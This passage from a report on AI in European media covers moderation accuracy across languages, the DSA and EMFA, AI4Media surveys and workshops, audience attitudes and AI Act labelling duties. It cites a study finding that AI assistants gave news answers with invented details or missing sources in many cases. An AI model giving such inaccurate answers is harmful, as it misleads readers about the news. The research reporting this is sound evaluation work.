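There is very little evidence for it. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues name no languages, datasets or performance measures, and do not say what the 10 to 20% is a share of. "High accuracy" can also mislead when abuse is rare. In the invented example, a filter that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate, compared with about 95% for the better of the two filters. A useful test would count missed abuse and wrong flags separately for each language.

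Large language models have since removed part of the data problem. Participants in 2023 mostly adapted older models such as BERT using labelled examples. A current model can apply a written policy to comments in many languages without such examples, and can take account of the surrounding conversation if the platform supplies it. But these models are still trained on much more English than Bengali, so good results in English do not show that the gap has closed. They also apply whatever definition of hate speech the platform gives them.

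### Combining law, self-regulation and communities

Krack and colleagues conclude that no single form of control is enough. Laws can give users enforceable rights, but they change slowly and depend on enforcement. Voluntary codes are more flexible, but companies can leave them or interpret them loosely. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, shows the limits of a company-funded body. In the second quarter of 2022, the board decided three cases, while users submitted 347,304.

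Communities can use local knowledge to moderate themselves. On Wikipedia, volunteers set and enforce most of the rules, with help from software that identifies likely vandalism, but bias and false information can still survive for some time. Networks such as Mastodon consist of many independently run servers. AI4Media's *Will the Digital Services Act (DSA) revolutionise the internet?* (2023) explains that no central authority can exclude even the most harmful material from the whole network, and that volunteer administrators have few resources.

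The main recommendations in the content moderation report follow from these weaknesses:

- Match the method to the material, since text, images and live video need different tools.
- Give moderators training and language skills suited to what they review, and disclose more about subcontractors and working conditions.
- Reconsider the one-hour deadline for terrorist material and the 24-hour target for hate speech, and discourage voluntary filters that block terrorist or copyright material at upload.
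- Publish how much of the removed hate speech was actually illegal.
- Create ways for researchers, archivists and courts to use removed material.

The case for a combination is convincing, but Krack and colleagues list conflicts that a combination does not resolve. Faster removal leaves less time to understand the context, and detailed explanations of the rules help people evade them. A regulator still has to decide which goal matters more in each case.

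### What the DSA changed

The DSA leaves platforms free to ban legal material, provided that their terms and conditions explain the rules and that they enforce them with due regard to fundamental rights. Its most direct help is for someone whose post a platform has restricted:

1. The platform must give specific reasons and disclose whether it used software to find the post or make the decision.
2. The user can complain to the platform, which can't leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software.
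3. The user can also take the dispute to an independent settlement body, whose decisions are not binding, or to court.

These rights correct mistakes one at a time, and only for people who complain. In the small-language example, 9,800 people would have to complain. Other rules address the system as a whole by requiring platforms to publish reports on their moderation, including indicators of how accurate their software is. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language, which could expose part of the moderation gap. They don't have to do this for languages such as Hindi and Bengali, although many people in Europe speak them.

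Krack and colleagues wrote before most of these rules applied, and warned that everything would depend on enforcement. The DSA has applied in full since February 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission issued the first fine under it, €120 million against X. The fine was for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' use of public data, not for wrongly removing posts.

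Researchers' access to platform data has improved, at least in law. Article 40 of the DSA gives them access to public data, and since October 2025 approved researchers have also been able to apply for unpublished platform data to study risks to society in the EU. This might eventually give them the records of removed posts that the workshop participants lacked. Companies that want to build moderation tools will not get data this way, because applicants have to be independent of commercial interests.

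### Meta's change of policy

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users. These community notes appear only if people who usually disagree rate them as helpful. Krack and colleagues wanted similar community moderation to be combined with other methods, but Meta used it in place of professional work. Requiring agreement makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but a false claim may get no note if people can't agree about it.

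Meta said at the same time that it would focus its automated systems on illegal material and serious violations, and act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. The company estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. That is a much lower share than in the invented example, but Meta was removing millions of items a day. Fewer automatic removals should reduce these mistakes but leave more abuse up until someone reports it. Speakers of languages that classifiers handle poorly already depended heavily on reports.

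### Should news organisations get special protection?

The EMFA gives recognised media a protection that other users do not have. The EMFA has applied since 8 August 2025, according to CADE's *European Media Freedom Act enters into application across the EU*. Before a very large platform removes or restricts a media organisation's material for breaking its terms, Article 18 requires it to explain why and allow 24 hours for a reply. ALIA's *European Media Freedom Act*, a guide from Luxembourg's media regulator, stresses that the platform may still remove the material afterwards.

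To qualify, an organisation must declare to the platform that it is editorially independent, that it answers to a regulator or a recognised system of self-regulation, and that it does not publish AI-generated material without human review. The European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026) explain how platforms should handle these declarations. The waiting period does not apply to illegal material, or when a platform acts on its DSA duties to protect minors and reduce risks to society. A platform might therefore be able to remove a false election story immediately.

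AI4Media had presented a stronger version of this idea at its 2023 policy workshops, that platforms should never remove legal editorial material from media organisations. At the Zurich workshop, many media professionals and researchers objected. Schjøtt Hansen and Krack (2023), in *AI4Media Results in Brief*, report that participants wanted platforms to remove hate speech even when a media organisation had published it. Only one participant thought that platforms should be free to act as they liked.

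Participants in Pisa were more sympathetic to the media. Schjøtt Hansen, Dutkiewicz and Krack (2023) report in *AI4Media Results in Brief* that many argued news organisations already follow editorial and ethical standards, and that several questioned whether private companies should have this much editorial power. Others pointed out that disinformation can be harmful without being illegal. At the smaller Amsterdam meeting, researchers asked who counts as media when anyone can open an account, and which country's law decides what is illegal. Krack and Schjøtt Hansen (2024) also report a warning in *AI4Media Results in Brief* that removing content can backfire.

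The best argument for protection is that news loses much of its value within a day, so a successful appeal a week later does little for the publisher or its readers. Editors can also be held responsible for what they publish in ways that most users can't. The 24-hour delay stops a classifier from removing a recognised outlet's lawful report before the outlet can object. The Global Governance Programme's *Rethinking media freedom in a platform driven world* supports targeted protection, with limits on who and what it covers, because platforms increasingly influence how people create and find information.

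But a recognised outlet can also publish falsehoods or hatred, and its reputation may make them more persuasive. Platforms also gain a new power to decide whether to accept an outlet's declaration, although they must consult the regulator or self-regulatory body if they have reasonable doubts about how the outlet is overseen. The EMFA's modest rule avoids the worst problem with the workshops' proposal, because it delays decisions without forcing platforms to keep all legal content. However, it doesn't help witnesses who post their own footage, and an organisation like the Syrian Archive, which preserves other people's videos, might not qualify as a media service.

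## What do media workers and audiences think of AI in news?

Media workers mostly welcome AI for routine tasks, while audiences become less comfortable the more of the reporting it does. The evidence on the two groups differs greatly in scale. AI4Media surveyed 52 media respondents and heard from fewer than 100 people at four workshops. It did not survey audiences, but other organisations have, in one case with more than 55,000 respondents.

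### The survey of 150 specialists

AI4Media launched its online survey in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released. *Online survey on AI for the media industry* (Tsalakanidou, 2022) analyses the answers of 98 AI researchers and 52 people connected with the media, who worked in 26 countries. The survey was meant for these two groups and did not sample the general public, although Tsalakanidou calls it a public survey. Only 28 of the 52 media respondents worked for public broadcasters or for media and entertainment companies. The others included regulators, academics and staff of non-governmental organisations. About 11 of the 52 were journalists.

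Respondents rated each risk from 1 (not worried) to 5 (very worried). Media respondents and researchers both worried most about unethical use, bias, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and harm to fundamental rights. They worried less about lost jobs and limits on human creativity. Media respondents ranked unexplainable AI above unethical use. They worried much more than the researchers about relying on AI's decisions, and more about echo chambers and the use of AI to silence voices in the media. The researchers worried more about attacks on AI software and about governments failing to regulate AI effectively. Tsalakanidou suggests the groups differ because researchers know how someone could attack these systems, while media staff have to rely on systems they don't understand. That is plausible, but the survey did not ask for reasons.

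When asked about risks to their own companies, media respondents worried most about investing heavily in AI and getting little in return. Copyright in AI-generated material was one of their smaller concerns, but by 2023 participants in two of the policy workshops had included it among their requests.

About 37 media respondents (71%) saw a clear benefit from AI for their organisation, three did not, and 12 were unsure. But 58% said their organisation had no AI strategy. The sample included regulators and non-governmental organisations, but even among broadcasters and media companies, only 46% had a strategy.

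Some of the survey's most striking percentages are based on very few people. Tsalakanidou reports that only 9% of respondents whose organisation had an AI strategy also had a clear framework for managing AI's risks, and warns that this could damage public trust in the media. But 22 of the 52 respondents (42%) worked for organisations with a strategy, and 9% of 22 is two people. Even if the 22 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been between 1% and 29%. About eight of the 13 respondents from large media networks (62%) had an AI strategy, compared with three of the ten from online news platforms (30%).

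The respondents also chose to take part, and people who use AI were probably more likely to do so. Among those at broadcasters and media companies, 73% said that their organisation had invested in AI in the past year. In the European Commission's *AI in the European Media Industry Outlook* (2025), only 35% of news media companies reported using AI tools in 2024, which was after the AI4Media survey. The two questions differ, but the gap suggests that AI4Media reached organisations that were unusually interested in AI.

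### What public broadcasters wanted from suppliers

Croatia's public broadcaster, HRT, hosted the March 2023 workshop in Zagreb. The 12 participants came from seven organisations with audiovisual archives. In *AI for Audiovisual Archives*, Schjøtt Hansen, Bocyte and colleagues (2023) found that these organisations wanted AI to support their public mission. They hoped to offer subtitles, sign language and services for schools and minorities. They also saw a use for software that measures how long politicians speak on air, or how often different groups appear.

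Most of this was still experimental. The archives were busy digitising old recordings, which software can't search until they are digital, and had little money or staff left for AI. They also lacked models for their languages. A speech recognition tool that works well in English won't make a Macedonian archive searchable if it handles Macedonian badly. Developing or buying a better one was expensive.

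The archives also depended on the suppliers of their media asset management systems, the software staff use to store and find recordings. Many of these systems are inflexible, so an archive may be unable to connect an open-source AI tool to its system even if the tool is free.

In one exercise, three groups imagined buying an AI system and decided where they could compromise. They could accept a supplier from another country, for example, but they would not give up these terms:

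- The archive keeps ownership of its data, which stay on local systems apart from temporary access for training.
- The product complies with the General Data Protection Regulation.
- It is modular, so that the archive can add or replace parts later.
- The supplier offers warranties and accepts liability if the product does not perform, with the option of a service agreement.
- The supplier proves that it behaves ethically and discloses enough for the archive to inform its own users.

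Outside the exercise, an archive with a small budget and a language that few people speak might find no supplier willing to accept all these terms. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues recommend that archives in neighbouring countries work together, since many of them have similar languages. Buying together might also give them more bargaining power.

Richer organisations had a related problem. In June 2024, the Netherlands Institute for Sound & Vision consulted 16 media and technology organisations, most of which had their own research staff or were active in AI development. They rarely used bought tools unchanged. The manager of a film archive explained that standard speech and object recognition fails on old films with poor sound and pictures. To improve it, the archive would have to give the developer some of its material, and many organisations feared that someone would misuse what they shared.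 A development manager at a public broadcaster asked whether archives could stay open if "there's no way to stop big tech from using our data".

Staff in these organisations were divided too. Some tried ChatGPT and similar tools before their employers had rules for them, while others feared losing creative work or facing more complicated procedures. One public broadcaster made its AI assistant optional, and some reluctant employees became interested after seeing colleagues benefit from it.

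### What the policy workshops agreed on

The three policy workshops of 2023 borrowed a method from participatory design in which designers make a provocative proposal, or "provotype", to bring out disagreements. Participants visited three corners of a room, one each for the media, research and regulation. In each corner, they had ten minutes to discuss three statements and post notes on whether they agreed.

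About 25 to 30 people attended in Zurich, 30 to 40 in Pisa and about ten in Amsterdam. The Zurich figure comes from Schjøtt Hansen and Krack's *Policies for a responsible future of AI and journalism*. The other two come from separate reports, both titled *What policies do we need to ensure a responsible future for AI*, by Schjøtt Hansen, Dutkiewicz and Krack for Pisa and by Krack and Schjøtt Hansen for Amsterdam.

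| Statement (shortened) | Zurich: journalists and media researchers | Pisa: AI4Media partners, many of them technologists | Amsterdam: legal and media scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI should increasingly write news | Most accepted it for some uses; a few strongly disagreed | Many said it depended on the use; some called it unstoppable | All wanted a milder statement |
| Media organisations should simply use easily accessible AI, such as OpenAI's | Many preferred a mix of outside and in-house tools | Clear agreement that this would be a problem | Clear agreement that this would be a problem |
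| AI research should never rely on big-tech funding | Nobody could see a way around such funding | Divided | Divided; many opposed relying on it fully |
| The use of AI should always be disclosed | Almost all agreed | Agreed on the principle but not on when or how much | Agreed on the principle but not on when, how or to whom |

The Zurich participants were the most specific about where generative AI could help. They suggested very local news, versions of existing stories for particular audiences, brainstorming, first drafts and copy-editing. Those who objected thought the writing was poor and its repetitive style would eventually bore readers. In Pisa, many participants argued that saving money should not be the only reason to use generative AI. Many in Amsterdam wanted to settle which tasks it was suitable for, and to what extent.

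People's jobs seem to have influenced their views on commercial models. Journalists knew that few newsrooms could afford to build their own. A note from the Zurich workshop read, "Who are these in-house developers at media organisations?", and participants there ranked responsible funding first on their list of wishes. An in-house system like the Danish publisher's recommender needs the kind of money and staff they said they lacked. The Pisa participants, many of whom develop AI themselves, asked for open-source models and for limits on AI's effect on the climate. The scholars in Amsterdam wanted less concentration of power and better protection of consumers, including from addictive design.

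The final white paper makes the participants sound more united than the separate workshop reports do. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues write in the white paper that everyone considered big-tech funding necessary and hard to avoid, but some people in Pisa fully agreed that research should never rely on it. They also write that the Amsterdam scholars believed big technology companies wanted strict regulation to eliminate small competitors, but Krack and Schjøtt Hansen describe a split, with some scholars arguing that the companies did not want to be regulated at all. The separate reports are probably more reliable here, since each covers a single discussion in more detail.

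None of the reports gives vote counts, and the wording of the statements affected the results, because words like "always", "never" and "all" are easy to object to. Nearly everyone rejected the statement that all uses of AI in the media should count as high-risk under the AI Act, but that result doesn't show how many uses they would have included. Some of the Amsterdam scholars wanted at least a few uses, such as AI-generated content, classed as high-risk.

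Mandatory disclosure had the broadest support, but many people in Pisa warned that if publishers labelled every minor use, the labels would become like cookie notices, which people click away without reading. Some suggested disclosing only uses with a large impact, and others wanted exceptions for films and entertainment. Some of the Amsterdam scholars thought the media should always disclose their use of AI. Nobody had asked readers how they would react to the labels.

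### How comfortable are audiences?

The European Commission's consumer survey covered 55,746 people in all 27 EU countries between July and October 2024. About 30% were not concerned about the growing amount of AI-generated content, and another 35% were slightly concerned but saw more of its positive side. Most respondents were also unconcerned or only slightly concerned about automated news reporting.

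Surveys by the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism suggest much less acceptance. In the institute's 2024 report, 52% of Americans and 63% of Britons said they would be uncomfortable with news produced mostly by AI, according to the broadcasting trade organisation IBC. People were more suspicious when the subject was politics or war, and more comfortable with AI in background tasks such as transcription and translation.

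The institute's 2025 survey on generative AI asked people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States about different divisions of labour:

| Who makes the news | Share of people comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Entirely AI | 12% |
| Mostly AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Mostly a journalist, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely a journalist | 62% |

These results don't necessarily contradict the Commission's. Someone who hears "automatic reporting" may think of football scores, and a person can be only slightly concerned about a practice and still uncomfortable with it. The countries surveyed also differ. The Reuters Institute's questions are more useful to an editor because they specify how much of the work AI does. Adding human oversight to mostly automated news raised comfort by only nine percentage points, so the "human in the loop" that many workshop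 participants asked for may reassure readers less than those participants expected. But the questions were hypothetical, and people may still read such articles when they come across them.

Audiences also get news from AI assistants, with no editor involved. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 *Digital News Report*, 7% of people used an assistant for news each week, and 15% of those under 25 did. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity that year. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

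The 45% includes answers with poor sourcing or missing context, not only false ones. The assessors also worked for organisations that compete with assistants for audiences, and they did not grade human reporting by the same standard. Companies have replaced the models tested in mid-2025 with much more capable ones, so the current rate may be quite different. The results also do not measure the accuracy of articles that a newsroom drafts with AI and then checks.

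### Do labels increase trust?

Experiments suggest that disclosing the use of AI, which almost everyone at the workshops supported, can make people trust accurate news less. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2024 with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Labelling a headline as false had an effect three times as large.

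People reacted this way because they assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely on its own. The label could therefore reduce trust in a newsroom even if it had used AI only for a first draft. The label also did not help readers tell true headlines from false ones.

Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found a similar effect in an American experiment with real AI-generated articles. Readers trusted the articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, but did not judge them less accurate or fair. The effect was concentrated among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism. It largely disappeared when the article also listed the sources used to generate it. This supports the workshop participants who wanted meaningful disclosure, since readers can check a list of sources.

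AI labels can be justified even if they reduce trust. Readers may want to know about AI use for reasons other than accuracy, such as wanting to support human journalists, and they can't make that choice if publishers hide it. But when labelling is voluntary, an honest publisher may lose trust that a competitor keeps by hiding its use of AI. A legal duty to label can reduce this disadvantage if it applies to both.

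### What the AI Act requires

The disclosure duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output so that software can detect its origin. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

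Publishers have a separate duty to readers. They must label deepfakes, and also AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. In practice:

- If a newspaper uses AI to draft a report on a council meeting, an editor reviews it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility, the report needs no label.
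- If a website publishes the same draft automatically, it must label it.
- If a broadcaster shows a deepfake of a politician, it must label the video even if an editor approved it. Satire and fiction also need disclosure, but in a form that does not spoil the work.

A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 lets recognised media use their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exemption, as Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission wants its non-binding guidelines on Article 50 to influence how national authorities enforce the law, according to Stephenson Harwood's *European Commission Adopts Guidelines on Article 50 Transparency Obligations*.

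The law therefore requires much less than the workshops' statement that publishers should always disclose AI. It is closer to the Pisa suggestion to label only the uses that matter most, and carefully edited articles avoid the loss of trust seen in the experiments. Some media organisations want stricter rules. *Generative AI and AV Archives*, from FIAT/IFTA, the international federation of television archives, recommends labelling all AI-generated elements, including transcriptions, but acknowledges that smaller archives may struggle to keep up.

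The exemption's weakness is that readers can't see how carefully an editor checked an unlabelled article, and a regulator would need the newsroom's records to find out.
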